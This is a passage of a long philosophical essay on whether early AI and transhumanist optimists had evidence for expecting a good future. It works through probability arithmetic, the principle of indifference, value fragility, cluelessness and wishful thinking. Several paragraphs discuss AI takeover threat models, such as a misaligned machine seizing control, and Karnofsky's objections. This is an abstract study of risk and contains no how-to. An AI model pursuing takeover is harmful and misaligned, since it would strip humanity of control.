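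Christiano's plans, at least, seem to have depended on his argument for optimism. He wrote that if he thought altruism was unlikely to win, he would work on changing that instead of on preventing disruptions. Yudkowsky says that when people challenged his reasons for building a superintelligence, he found new reasons for the same plan, and that he held arguments he disliked to a far higher standard than his own. So for about six years his belief did not really depend on the arguments he gave for it, although he did abandon it once he understood what his design would do.

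## The case that hope filled a gap in the evidence

Christiano at least gave a reason to expect good outcomes. Sceptics think such reasons were rare. In their view, the early optimists had plenty of evidence that powerful technology was coming but almost none that it would turn out well, so their confidence that it would came mostly from hope.

A commenter under *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* wrote that the transhumanist future "requires the same technological progress that can result in technological extinction". The commenter had played video games since childhood and had cheered for every faster graphics chip, the kind of chip AI companies now use to train their models.

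### One technology, two outcomes

A little algebra shows how much follows from this. Let t be the probability that the technology arrives. If it does, let g be the probability that it leads to a good future, and r the probability that it leads to ruin, meaning extinction or something about as bad. These need not add up to 1, because the result could fall somewhere in between. Assume for now that neither the glorious future nor this kind of ruin can happen without the technology. Then:

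probability of a good future = t × g

probability of ruin = t × r

odds of good to ruin = (t × g) ÷ (t × r) = g ÷ r

The t cancels out. Suppose g is 0.5 and r is 0.3, and news of faster progress raises t from 0.2 to 0.8.

| Outcome | t = 0.2 | t = 0.8 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Good future | 10% | 40% |
| Ruin | 6% | 24% |
| Something in between | 4% | 16% |
| Technology does not arrive | 80% | 20% |
| Odds of good to ruin | 5 to 3 | 5 to 3 |

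Someone who hears the news is right to think that the good future and ruin have each become four times as likely. The better chance of a good future helps explain why progress in computing felt like a reason for optimism, but a person who thinks only about the first row of the table won't notice that ruin has become more likely too.

Progress of this kind therefore doesn't help distinguish between the two outcomes, because both require the technology to arrive. A chart of falling computer prices is equally probable before either. Moravec's price curves, Drexler's living cells and Good's machines that design better machines all raise t without helping with g or r, which is why Joy and Kurzweil could draw opposite conclusions from much the same forecasts. The algebra doesn't depend on any discovery made after 2012, so any of these writers could have done it.

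The t cancels only if the evidence is solely about whether the technology arrives. An optimist needed evidence that could also change g and r, such as evidence that the technology would come slowly or that cautious people would build it.

### What ignorance allows

An optimist might reply that if nobody knows g or r, we should treat good and bad outcomes as equally probable, which at least gives humanity an even chance. This reply relies on the principle of indifference, which holds that alternatives are equally probable if we know of no reason to favour one of them. The economist John Maynard Keynes named the principle, though he criticised it. The principle works well enough for a prize behind one of three doors, where it gives each door a probability of one third.

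Nobody knows how many possible futures there are, and if we treat each as equally likely, the probability of a good one depends on how we divide them. It is one half if we list only a good future and a bad one, but one third if we list a good future, extinction and permanent tyranny. An optimist could list extinction, a good future in which people stay biological and a good future in which they merge with machines, and arrive at two thirds. Bad futures are no easier to count. *varieties of doom* objects to asking for a single probability of doom, because the word covers several outcomes that people tend to treat as one.

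The philosopher John Norton shows in the University of Pittsburgh's *HPS 0628 Paradox* that careless use of the principle can even break the rules of probability. Suppose we know nothing about a thing's colour. It is either red or not red, so the principle gives red a probability of one half. By the same reasoning, black and blue each get one half. The three add up to 3/2, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 1.

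Dividing the possibilities as finely as we can and treating the smallest pieces as equally likely doesn't solve the problem for anything that varies continuously, because there are no smallest pieces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The chance that a cube has sides of half a foot or less seems to be 1/2. But the same cubes have faces of up to 1/4 of a square foot and volumes of up to 1/8 of a cubic foot, which suggest chances of 1/4 and 1/8.

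Human survival has the same problem. Suppose we know nothing about the risk of extinction, and treat every possible chance of surviving the next century as equally probable. The average is then 1/2. But we could just as well treat every possible chance of surviving one year as equally probable. If that chance is p and stays the same, the chance of surviving a century is p¹⁰⁰, and its average is:

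∫p¹⁰⁰ dp = 1/101

If we know nothing about humanity's prospects and so treat every possible outcome as equally likely, the chance that humanity survives the century depends on how we count the outcomes. The chance is 50 per cent if we count only survival and extinction, but about 1 per cent if we count extinction in each of the 100 years as a separate outcome.

Shackel argues in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* that there are only two strategies for escaping contradictions like these. Roughly, we can separate the question into several different questions, or we can try to show that it has a single right answer. The physicist Edwin Jaynes tried the second. He required that we assign the same probabilities in two versions of a problem whenever we have the same knowledge about both, and in some cases this leaves only one possible answer. But no one has shown that the long-run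 future is one of those cases.

Defenders of the principle of indifference say that unequal probabilities would imply knowledge we don't have. Critics answer that someone who is completely ignorant should give a range, perhaps from 0 to 1, or no number at all. Neither view offers much support for optimism. If a probability of one half comes from how we divided the possibilities, someone who wants a good future can choose a division that favours it, perhaps without realising.

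### The narrow target

Lack of evidence would justify only uncertainty. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) went further and argued that g is small unless people act to raise it. He claimed that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the minds that shape it inherit human morality in detail. He would have been happy with strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand, but he thought that minds without human values would produce something dull.

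If the designers of a powerful machine gave it almost everything people value but left out boredom, it might find one excellent experience and repeat it forever. If they left out the idea that feelings should be about something real, it might constantly feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend when it had done neither. Yudkowsky also imagined a machine that made real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he wasn't sure this was possible.

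If a good future needs all of these things, even a small chance of getting each one wrong adds up. With 20 essential values and a 95 per cent chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting them all right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. This assumes that the errors are independent, and they may not be. A method that taught a machine to understand friendship might well teach it about boredom too. If the designers could only get every value right or every value wrong, the chance of success would still be 95 per cent.

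Yudkowsky argues that repeating one experience forever is pointless only to a mind that gets bored. He is responding to many people's feeling that a very intelligent machine would see how pointless such repetition is. Someone new to a town will try several restaurants to find a good one. If they never tired of any dish, they could then order the best one every night without making a mistake. A machine with a fixed goal will likewise explore for as long as exploring helps, then stick with the best option it has found.

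The economist Robin Hanson had read all the essays leading up to this one and still disagreed. He asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky answered that people call the result fortunate because they judge it by the values evolution gave them. He guessed that intelligent aliens were very likely to feel something like pleasure and pain, and might well share the human desire for novelty. He thought both were less likely in a carelessly built self-improving program. These rough guesses show that he did not think human values were equally fragile in every respect.

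Another reply is that a good world could come about as a side effect. According to *On the fragility of values*, a machine with a complete account of human values and one minor extra goal would still produce a good world, so the danger lies in stating the values wrongly. A reader objected that people can get plenty of something nobody is trying to maximise, such as the carbon dioxide the modern economy produces. That is true, but people produce carbon dioxide because burning fuel is useful to them. To expect happy people as a side effect, we would need to know why they would be useful to the machine.

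The narrow target also matters less if nobody has overwhelming power. Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different values tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. Two neighbours with slightly different values can live in much the same way, because neither has the power to rebuild the whole street. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore much stronger if a single machine takes control than if power stays divided.

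Yudkowsky compared optimists to someone who keeps thinking of new reasons why a randomly chosen lottery ticket will win. The comparison holds only if people choose the future at random. Nearly every way of assembling an aircraft's parts would produce something that can't fly, but aircraft fly because engineers don't assemble them at random. Similarly, the number of possible bad futures makes a good one unlikely only if people are bad at aiming for it. In 2009 there was little evidence about how well people could aim, because hardly anyone had tried to give a powerful machine good values.

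### No guarantee of a fair world

Some optimists may have had no estimate of g. In *Beyond the Reach of God* (2008), Yudkowsky blames his early mistakes on "a disbelief in the Future's vulnerability". This was more a feeling that everything would be all right in the end than a belief he had ever put into words.

To get rid of the feeling, he imagined a universe that runs on the rules of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A cell with three living neighbours will be alive at the next step, a cell with two will stay as it is, and any other cell will be dead. The game can in principle carry out any computation, so a large enough grid might contain thinking beings. None of the rules depends on their welfare. If the rules lead to a tyrant torturing people and dying happy, that is what happens. Yudkowsky thinks our universe is like this, and that many people who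 have given up religion still reason as if something would step in before things got too bad.

Yudkowsky gives technology as one example. People may believe that it has done so much good that no new invention could do enough harm to outweigh it. They can defend this with the historical record, as Simon did for food and metals, but Yudkowsky suspects that the belief often comes from a feeling that such a disaster is not allowed. As a test, he suggests trying to picture a universe with consistent laws in which the disaster happens. Anyone who can't picture even one is not yet ready to discuss how probable the disaster is.

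This is good advice, and it refutes the claim that a good future was inevitable. But it gives no reason to expect a bad one, since the laws of physics allow both extinction and a good future. Yudkowsky ends the essay by suggesting that people might one day build the safeguards that nature lacks.

### Replies that only weaken pessimism

The same algebra applies to pessimists. Because t cancels out, rapid progress in AI since 2012 does not by itself favor ruin over a good future. Someone who lost hope because AI improved so quickly has to explain how the improvement lowered g or raised r. Ruby's explanation is that faster progress left less time to prepare.

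The commenter can also be asked to justify the figure of over 99 per cent. One participant in the thread under *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* asked what the commenter knew that other LessWrong pessimists, who gave lower figures, did not. The participant who doubted any figure above 80 per cent listed things nobody knows, including how governments will treat AI, whether AI systems could do the research needed to make AI safe, and whether weaker AI will change the world before superintelligence arrives.

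Because the figure applied only to business as usual, the overall probability must be lower. With a 70 per cent chance of business as usual and a 20 per cent chance of extinction otherwise, it would be:

0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.2 = about 75 per cent

The commenter also described business as usual as research that continues until someone builds a general AI with the wrong goals. That description already assumes much of the conclusion, so the 99 per cent figure is less impressive than it seems.

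Pessimists can fill a gap in the evidence with fear as easily as optimists can fill it with hope. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, the writer's father explains predictions of doom as people projecting their fear of death onto the world. His generation had heard that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s, and later ones worried about the year 2000 and the Mayan calendar. In *requiem for a transhuman timeline*, a former optimist thinks despair has "successfully camouflaged itself as good epistemology". If these two are right, we should trust confident pessimists less, but not necessarily trust confident optimists more.

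Other critics argue that ruin is hard to bring about too. *The bullseye framework* argues that advanced AI will be flawed, especially at tasks nobody built it for, such as taking over the world. If there is an 80 per cent chance that a powerful machine has bad goals, but only a 30 per cent chance that such a machine could take over, the chance of a takeover is 24 per cent. A reader replied that companies will want machines that can plan, persuade people, break into computer systems and run large organisations, and that these skills overlap a great deal with those needed to take control. That seems a good reason to doubt the 30 per cent figure, but not to ignore the difference between having bad goals and being able to take over.

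*Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution* argues against dividing the future into ruin and utopia. It predicts a more gradual transition and a world that remains a compromise between many parties, possibly including AIs that people can trade with. If so, r is smaller than pessimists think, but g may also be smaller than optimists think, depending on what they count as good. Someone who only wants humanity to survive and live well could be satisfied with many of these compromises, while a transhumanist who expected to live for thousands of years might be disappointed by most of them.

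### Who has the burden of proof

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that the burden of proof lies on people who predict failure. An AI takeover is a rather specific event, so he thinks we should start by assuming it is not certain. He gave humanity more than a 10 per cent chance of avoiding one even if the AI safety field stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. In his scenario, AI systems of roughly human ability turn out to be fairly easy to make safe. Safe systems then greatly outnumber dangerous ones, and people use the safe ones to find flaws in other systems and show governments where the dangers are.

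Karnofsky considered three main objections:

- AI could become far more capable than its supervisors before people have had much use of safe, human-level systems.
- Even human-level systems might be hard to build without harmful ambitions.
- A few dangerous systems might cause a catastrophe even if safe ones greatly outnumbered them.

He thought each of these objections was less than 50 per cent likely to be right. But if each has a 40 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 per cent. Even if any one of them would be enough to cause failure, the remaining 22 per cent is more than the 10 per cent he was defending, but it would not make a good future more likely than not.

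Yudkowsky and Karnofsky each think the outcome that needs more explaining is the more specific one, but they disagree about which outcome that is. Yudkowsky sees good futures as a tiny part of everything that could happen, while Karnofsky sees a takeover as one event among many. But how specific an outcome looks depends on how finely we divide the alternatives, which is the same problem that undermined the principle of indifference. Counting outcomes therefore can't settle which side has the burden of proof.

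A fairer rule is that anyone who makes a confident estimate should give reasons for it. By that rule, Karnofsky has a good case against someone who puts the chance of ruin at 99 per cent, because that person must explain why every plausible way of avoiding it is very unlikely to work. The rule also applies to the early optimists who called a good future probable. Karnofsky's argument doesn't provide the reasons they needed, because he denied only that failure was nearly certain, and he also thought danger was likely by default.

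### Replies that could rescue optimism

One defence of the optimists is that ruin could come without the new technology. I. J. Good thought in 1965 that humanity might not survive without an ultraintelligent machine. If he was right, the chances without the machine might have been 20 per cent for a good future and 60 per cent for ruin, perhaps through nuclear war. With g still at 0.5 and r at 0.3, raising t from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the probability of a good future from 26 to 44 per cent and reduces the probability of ruin from 54 to 36 per cent. In that case, progress is evidence for a good future over a bad one.

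The result reverses if the world without the machine was fairly safe. If that world had a 70 per cent chance of a good future and a 10 per cent chance of ruin, the same news lowers the probability of a good future from 66 to 54 per cent and raises the probability of ruin from 14 to 26 per cent. So this defence works only for someone who had reason to think the technology was safer than doing without it, and that requires some idea of g and r. The defence also can't justify the hope of living for thousands of years, which depended on the technology in any case.

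A more promising reply is that people choose which technologies to build and how to build them, so g and r are not fixed. Suppose there are two routes to advanced AI. The careful route has a 70 per cent chance of leading to a good future and a 10 per cent chance of leading to ruin. For the careless route, the figures are 30 and 50 per cent. If people are equally likely to take either, the averages are the g of 0.5 and r of 0.3 in the table above. The odds depend heavily on how likely people are to be careful:

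| Chance of taking the careful route | g | r | Odds of good to ruin |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.9 to 1 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 0.18 | 3.4 to 1 |

This reply also answers the narrow-target argument, because people who choose carefully are not aiming at random. But the fact that people can choose doesn't show that they will choose well. The commenter thought that markets and governments would push people towards the careless route. To justify their optimism, early optimists needed evidence that people tend to hold back when a technology looks dangerous.

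Some evidence of this kind existed. In 1974 leading molecular biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. Researchers largely complied, and after a conference at Asilomar in California the following year they resumed under safety rules. An optimist could reasonably have taken this as evidence that scientists could recognise a danger before it killed anyone. But the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly built an enormous programme to make them. Both stories were public by the 1990s, and a writer who compared them would have learned more about g and r than from any chart of computer prices.

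## The view that no forecast was warranted, and hope that needs no forecast

The biologists' pause of 1974 suggests that people will hold back from dangerous technology, while the secret Soviet weapons programme suggests the opposite. Someone who knew about both in 2005 had no agreed way to weigh one against the other, so perhaps nobody was entitled to call a good future probable or improbable. Crawford's essay on altruists and fanatics ended close to this view, in deep uncertainty, where there is no principled way to assign precise probabilities. Other writers set forecasting aside and defend optimism as a way of acting.

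### Reasons that do not cancel out

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves asks whether we can ever tell which of our actions will have the best consequences. Helping an old lady across the road delays her and the helper by a few seconds, and they go on to delay others. Some of those others will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg. A small kindness therefore changes who is born, and everything they and their descendants do.

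These effects probably don't add up to nothing. A person who takes 10,000 steps, each forwards or backwards at random, ends up on average about 80 steps from where they started. But Greaves thinks we can ignore such effects when deciding what to do. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might not helping her, by an exactly matching chain of events. We have no reason to think one chain more likely than the other, so they cancel out. Greaves admits that this principle of indifference leads to contradictions if people apply it to everything, but thinks it is safe for matching cases like these.

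She contrasts this with "complex cluelessness", which arises when we have some reasons to think one action will have much better unforeseen consequences, other reasons to think the alternative will, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Charity evaluators count the young children whose lives the nets save. But saving children also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. The political scientist Emily Clough raised the further worry that when foreigners pay for health services, governments may do less to provide their own.

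An argument about overpopulation relies on different facts from an argument about underpopulation, and either could be much stronger than the other. Greaves therefore rejects the idea that we should give a claim a probability of one half whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

Greaves was comparing actions, but forecasts of the long-run future raise the same problem. Falling child mortality and the decency of most people's long-term values are reasons to expect a good future, but competition between states and the difficulty of giving a machine human values are reasons to expect a bad one. Nobody has a common scale for weighing these reasons against each other.

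### A range of probabilities

Greaves explores the idea that a person in this position should have imprecise probabilities, which are a set of probabilities instead of a single number. The set is like a committee whose members have read the same evidence and reached different but defensible estimates. The person believes only what the whole committee agrees on. If the members' probabilities for a good future run from 30 to 70 per cent, the person can say that a good future is possible but not certain, and cannot say whether it is more likely than not.

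Giving a good future a probability of anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent differs from giving it a probability of 50 per cent. Suppose news arrives that is twice as likely if the future will be good as if it will be bad. It doubles the odds of a good future, so someone at 50 per cent moves to 67 per cent and becomes an optimist. Someone with the range moves to between 46 and 82 per cent, and still can't say that a good future is more likely than not. News two and a half times as likely if the future will be good would have raised the whole range above 50 per cent.

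In *Simplifying cluelessness*, Trammell (2019) describes cluelessness as having no idea what to do, and distinguishes it from choosing between actions whose results could vary widely. A roulette player, for example, may win or lose a fortune but knows the odds exactly.

One weakness of this approach is that the ends of the range are as hard to justify as a single number. It is hard to say, for example, why one end should be 30 per cent rather than 25 or 40. If the evidence supported a range from 55 to 80 per cent, an optimist would be justified without a precise estimate. The agnostic therefore has to show that reasonable estimates fell on both sides of one half. The disagreements in the earlier polls are evidence of this, but not proof.

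### The need to act

One objection is that people have to act anyway. In 2005 governments and companies were already deciding how much to spend on nanotechnology and AI, and they couldn't wait for philosophers to settle the probabilities.

Suppose a government can rush a technology, do nothing, or develop it carefully. Rushing is worth 100 units if it goes well and −100 if it goes badly, and doing nothing is worth 0. Developing it carefully reduces the harm of failure to 20 units but subtracts 5 units either way, so it is worth 95 if it goes well and −25 if it goes badly. The table gives the average value of each choice, weighted by probability, at both ends of the range.

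| Choice | If the chance of success is 30% | If the chance of success is 70% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rush | −40 | 40 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Develop carefully | 11 | 59 |

If the only choices are to rush or do nothing, the committee disagrees. Greaves compares three rules for such cases. A liberal rule allows any choice unless every member prefers the same alternative, so the government may do either. A restrictive rule forbids a choice if any member prefers an alternative, so the government may do neither. The third rule makes it indeterminate whether either choice is permissible. Greaves tentatively prefers the third rule because it best explains why such decisions feel so uncomfortable. Under the liberal rule, the government would be like Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two equally good piles of hay, and should just pick one.

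Adding the careful choice removes the difficulty because it beats the other two across the whole range. Someone without a forecast can therefore still have good reasons to act. But an option like this won't always exist, and a careful programme may be useless if a rival rushes ahead.

A more basic objection is that a rational person should just settle on a precise probability. Greaves allows that this may be right. A commenter on *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, a forum post about the philosopher's work, agrees that there are strong arguments for precise probabilities, and adds that cluelessness would also affect decisions about one's own interests. Greaves makes much the same point about choosing a job, having children or giving up caffeine. Most people make these choices without much distress, so perhaps distress about doing good is a mistake.

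The agnostic can reply that having to act provides no new evidence. A walker at an unmarked fork has to take one of the paths, but that gives them no reason to believe the path they take leads to the village. If reasonable people could have settled on either 60 or 40 per cent, neither the optimist nor the pessimist was irrational. But the optimist still lacked the positive justification the LessWrong commenter asked for, since the same evidence would have supported the opposite conclusion just as well.

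### Worth trying without being probable

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), Christian Tarsney asks whether we can expect to improve the far future if we can hardly predict it. He notes that experts often do little better than chance when they forecast politics and economics, and that he knows of no collection of forecasts that extend more than a century ahead. He models the difficulty of prediction using precise probabilities.

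In his main example, a donor has $1 million. Spending it on public health in poor countries would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life, which he counts as one unit. He makes the deliberately cautious assumption that spending it on reducing the risk of extinction would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion. The benefit would last until some event cancelled it, such as a later catastrophe that kills everyone anyway, or the arrival of another civilisation that would have replaced ours.

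Let r be the yearly rate of such events. The chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt), which adds up to about 1/r years of benefit. If people stay on Earth and each year of civilisation is worth 600,000 units, the expected value of the donation is:

2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 600,000 ÷ r = 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ ÷ r

This is more than one unit only if r is below about 12 in a billion, which Tarsney calls an extremely demanding condition. If people settle other stars, the value of civilisation eventually grows with the cube of time, and the donation beats public health as long as r is below about 1 in 7,400.

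Tarsney then allows for uncertainty about the assumptions. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that people will settle the stars and, if they do, one chance in a thousand that cancelling events happen no more than once in a million years. These possibilities alone make the donation worth at least 47 units. Adding a small chance of enormous populations of simulated minds raises the figure above 100 billion. He is uneasy about this result because it lets tiny probabilities of huge benefits decide what people should do.

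Tarsney's calculation shows that work towards a good future can be worthwhile even if that future is very improbable. Yudkowsky and colleagues could therefore consistently decline to make a forecast in 2010 and still call for research on Friendly AI. But the calculation is partly optimistic, because Tarsney counts each future year of civilisation as a benefit. If those years were bad on balance, preventing extinction would do harm. *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls* suggests that the belief that they would be good on balance may have an evolutionary explanation.

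### Optimism as an attitude

Max More, the leader of the Extropians, wrote his first essay on dynamic optimism in 1990. A Czech translation, *Dynamický optimismus* (More, 1998), defines it as a positive, empowering and rational attitude towards what individuals and groups can do. In *PHIL/PSYCH* (More, 1997), a mailing-list message, he announced a new version that listed twelve characteristics of dynamic optimists and suggested psychological principles for thinking like one. Because this is advice about how to live rather than a forecast, it would be odd to assign it a probability.

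More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles*, contrasts this "practical optimism" with passive faith, which he describes as confidence that God, the state or even extraterrestrials will solve our problems. A practical optimist admits that the problems exist and starts working on them. But More also predicted in the same document that the coming decades would bring changes "transforming our lives for the better", citing rising living standards, accelerating technology and the growing number of researchers. These are grounds for a forecast, much like Simon's, and calling optimism an attitude does not remove the need for them. Bostrom separated the attitude from the forecast more carefully, writing in *Transhumanist Values* that "transhumanism does not entail technological optimism", because people could misuse future technology as well as benefit from it.

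The philosopher Karl Popper called optimism a duty. He thought that the future was open and nobody could predict it, so people should fight for a better world rather than prophesy evil. This duty requires people not to treat failure as settled. It can't require them to believe that things will go well, since Popper denied that anyone could know that.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch proposed that all evils come from a lack of knowledge. He reasoned that if the laws of physics allow something, such as curing a disease, people can fail to do it only because they don't know how. He meant this mainly as a way to explain failures, not as a guarantee of success. His principle supports the claim that a good future was possible, but it doesn't show that the necessary knowledge would come in time, since a patient can die of a curable disease the year before someone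 finds the cure. The principle also seems a strange explanation for the Soviet weapons programme, whose scientists knew a great deal. Deutsch could answer that the Soviet Union lacked moral and political knowledge, but almost any evil could be explained that way.

### Danaher's modest version

The philosopher John Danaher examined such views in a 2022 paper, "Techno-optimism". He describes techno-optimism as the stance that good does or will prevail over bad, and that technology plays a key role in this. People can hold it in stronger or weaker forms, depending on whether they think that good prevails already or only will later, that technology is responsible for nearly all of this or only part of it, and that good will prevail whatever people choose or only if they choose well.

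In outline, Danaher thinks that any defence of techno-optimism needs four premises:

1. A standard for what counts as good and bad.
2. Some facts about the present or the future.
3. A judgement that, by this standard, the facts mean that good prevails.
4. A reason to think that technology plays a key role in bringing this about.

The standard matters most for a forecast like Moravec's, which is good by his standard and a disaster by many other people's.

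Danaher discusses five objections to techno-optimism. Techno-optimists may have the wrong values, or people may get used to each improvement and feel no better off. Growth may damage the environment it depends on. Optimism may be irrational because it goes beyond the evidence. And technology may not be enough without good institutions. He concludes that the strong forms of techno-optimism cannot withstand these objections, but a modest form may. In the modest form, people can make good prevail with the help of technology, provided they build institutions that can develop, choose and correct it.

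He has effectively accepted the last objection and made good institutions part of the view. The modest version still needs evidence, but less of it. Suppose people's efforts can raise the chance of a good future from 10 to 20 per cent. A modest optimist can say that those efforts matter a great deal, but it would still be wrong to expect a good future, because the chance of failure is 80 per cent. The treaty that protected the ozone layer is good evidence for the modest version, since it shows that people can sometimes correct a technology before the worst happens.

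### Beliefs that help to make themselves true

The American philosopher William James offered a bolder defence. He imagined a climber who can escape from a mountain only by leaping over a gap. The leap is more likely to succeed if the climber is confident, and hesitation may lead to fear and a fall. Waiting for evidence that the leap will succeed would be a mistake, because that evidence depends partly on the climber's confidence.

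Some arithmetic shows how far this goes. Let b be the climber's confidence, as a number from 0 to 1, and suppose that:

chance of success = 0.4 + 0.5 × b

A climber who is 60 per cent confident of success has a 70 per cent chance of it, and one who is certain has a 90 per cent chance. Only a confidence of 80 per cent matches the chance it produces. Confidence improves the climber's chance, but a climber who is certain still overestimates it.

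One person's confidence can greatly affect whether a leap succeeds, but it has almost no effect on the fate of humanity. For James's argument to work on that scale, optimism has to spread to many people and lead them to act usefully. It may instead discourage useful action. A climber who is sure the rope is sound may not check it, and someone who is sure superintelligence will be kind has little reason to work on making it so.

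James also set conditions in "The Will to Believe" (1896). He thought people could let their feelings decide what to believe only when evidence couldn't settle the question, when the choice was real and important to them, and when they couldn't avoid choosing. The early optimists met most of these conditions, but not the last, because they could have worked for a good future without believing it was probable, as Ruby does now. If Ruby is right that most people can't work hard on a plan they expect to fail, some optimists may not have been able to do this in practice.

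### When hope is rational

Philosophers who write about hope mostly start from the idea that to hope for something is to want it and think it possible, but many think hope involves more than this. In *How We Hope* (2013), Adrienne Martin considers two patients in an early trial of a cancer drug. They want a cure equally badly and agree that the chance is below one per cent, but one has high hopes and the other does not. Martin thinks the hopeful patient treats the chance as good enough to justify planning, imagining and feeling in certain ways.

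Philip Pettit gave a related account of hope in 2004. Someone facing poor odds may lose heart with every piece of bad news, and can avoid this by resolving to act as if the odds were better. Pettit's account fits Ruby's "creating space for miracles" fairly well. Ruby can make this resolution and still report a chance of 3 per cent, because the resolution is only about what to do.

These accounts suggest some conditions for rational hope. The outcome has to be possible on the evidence. The person has to estimate its probability honestly, however much they want it. And acting on the hope has to be worth what they give up for it, including other plans. The patient can reasonably join the trial and look forward to recovering, but should still write a will.

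By these conditions, it was rational in 2005 to hope for lives of a thousand years, provided that people also prepared for the technology to go wrong. Drexler did both when he called for active shields, but an enthusiast who quoted the first half of Good's sentence and forgot the proviso only hoped.

### Jonas and the bad forecast

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas thought hope was a poor guide to powerful technology. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that when humanity's existence is at stake, people should give more weight to a forecast of doom than to a forecast of bliss. He reasoned that evolution takes small steps and can survive its mistakes, while technology takes large steps and soon becomes hard to stop. He also held that people may gamble with their own savings but have no right to gamble with the existence of everyone else.

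Jonas allowed people to risk everything to prevent an even worse disaster, but not to improve a tolerable life. This exception might have covered Good, who thought in 1965 that humanity's survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine, but it would not have covered Yudkowsky's wish in 1996 to end disease and old age as soon as possible. By 1999 Yudkowsky was also worried about nanotechnological warfare, a reason Jonas would have had to take more seriously.

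Jonas's rule is hard to apply when every choice comes with a forecast of doom. Deutsch argued that a society that stops creating knowledge will sooner or later meet a problem it can't solve, so holding back can be fatal too. The rule works best when the cautious choice is fairly safe, as it was for the biologists in 1974, who lost little by pausing some experiments.

Jonas was also giving advice about decisions, and high stakes don't make a disaster more probable. A homeowner can insure against a fire without expecting one. Jonas could agree with an optimist that the chance of a good future was 70 per cent and still refuse to gamble on it. His rule can therefore show that some of the early optimists were reckless, but not that their beliefs were unjustified.

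### Whether this defence fits the early optimists

Optimism can be treated as an attitude or a hope when the optimists urged others to act without claiming to know the result. This mostly describes Drexler, as well as Yudkowsky and colleagues in 2010. It also describes More when he was giving advice, but not when he was predicting better lives.

The view that early optimism was hope, and so needed no forecast, does not work for people who stated probabilities. Kurzweil gave humanity a better than even chance of survival, and respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave good outcomes an average probability of 52 per cent. Evidence could support or undermine both claims. Ruby's "justified, but not obvious" was also a defence of an expectation. Saying now that such optimism was only ever an attitude replaces these claims with one that needs far fewer grounds.

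The young Yudkowsky is a difficult case because he both urged action and expected it to turn out well. Rushing to build a superintelligence was a good plan only if the machine would be benevolent, so he couldn't defend the plan without defending his forecast that it would be.

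## Whether wishes shaped the forecasts

The young Yudkowsky, Moravec and Kurzweil all expected things to go well. The LessWrong commenter suspected that such people were projecting their hopes, meaning that their hopes raised the probability they gave to a good future above what they would have given if they hadn't cared about it. Psychologists and economists have tested similar claims on students, football fans and people waiting for electric shocks, but rarely on futurists.

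### A model of wishful thinking

The economist Guy Mayraz turned the idea into a formula. Mayraz (2013), in *Wishful Thinking*, starts with p(x), the probability a person would give to an outcome x if they had nothing at stake. If u(x) is how much the outcome is worth to them, the probability they actually believe is proportional to:

p(x) × e^(ψ × u(x))

Here e is about 2.718, and ψ (psi) measures how strongly the person's wishes affect their beliefs. A wishful thinker has a positive ψ, a pessimist has a negative one, and someone whose wishes make no difference has a ψ of zero.

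Suppose ψ is 1, a good future is worth 1, and a bad one is worth 0. The odds a person assigns to a good future are then e (about 2.7) times the odds the evidence supports.

| Probability on the evidence | Probability believed | Shift in percentage points |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 12.5% | 7.5 |
| 27% | 50.1% | 23.1 |
| 38% | 62.5% | 24.5 |
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 95% | 98.1% | 3.1 |

The shift is largest for probabilities in the middle of the range, where the evidence is least conclusive, as the commenter's charge would lead us to expect. Anyone whose evidence supported a probability between about 27 and 50 per cent would wrongly conclude that a good future was more likely than not.

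The same happens with quantities such as prices. If a person's uncertainty follows a bell curve, wishing moves their best guess in proportion to the variance, so doubling the width of the curve quadruples the shift.

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. A wish acts like evidence that is e times as probable in a good future as in a bad one, although a wish is not evidence. Mayraz points out that wishful thinkers judge as if Nature had chosen the outcome with their interests in mind, even if they don't believe it did. Yudkowsky tried to get rid of a very similar feeling by imagining a universe that runs on the rules of the Game of Life.

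Nobody has measured ψ for a futurist, and the results depend heavily on both ψ and the stakes. If the good future were worth 5 instead of 1, a futurist following the formula would judge an even chance to be 99.3 per cent. Some transhumanists hoped to live for thousands of years, and with stakes that large the formula could produce almost any degree of bias. Experiments would have to show whether people behave this way.

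### Farmers and bakers

Mayraz tested the model on 145 Oxford students. Each student looked at 12 charts of wheat prices, adapted from real share prices, and predicted a later price between £4,000 and £16,000. Mayraz randomly assigned about half of the students to be "farmers", who earned more if the price turned out high, and the rest to be "bakers", who earned more if it turned out low. All the students also earned a bonus for accuracy, and none could affect the price.

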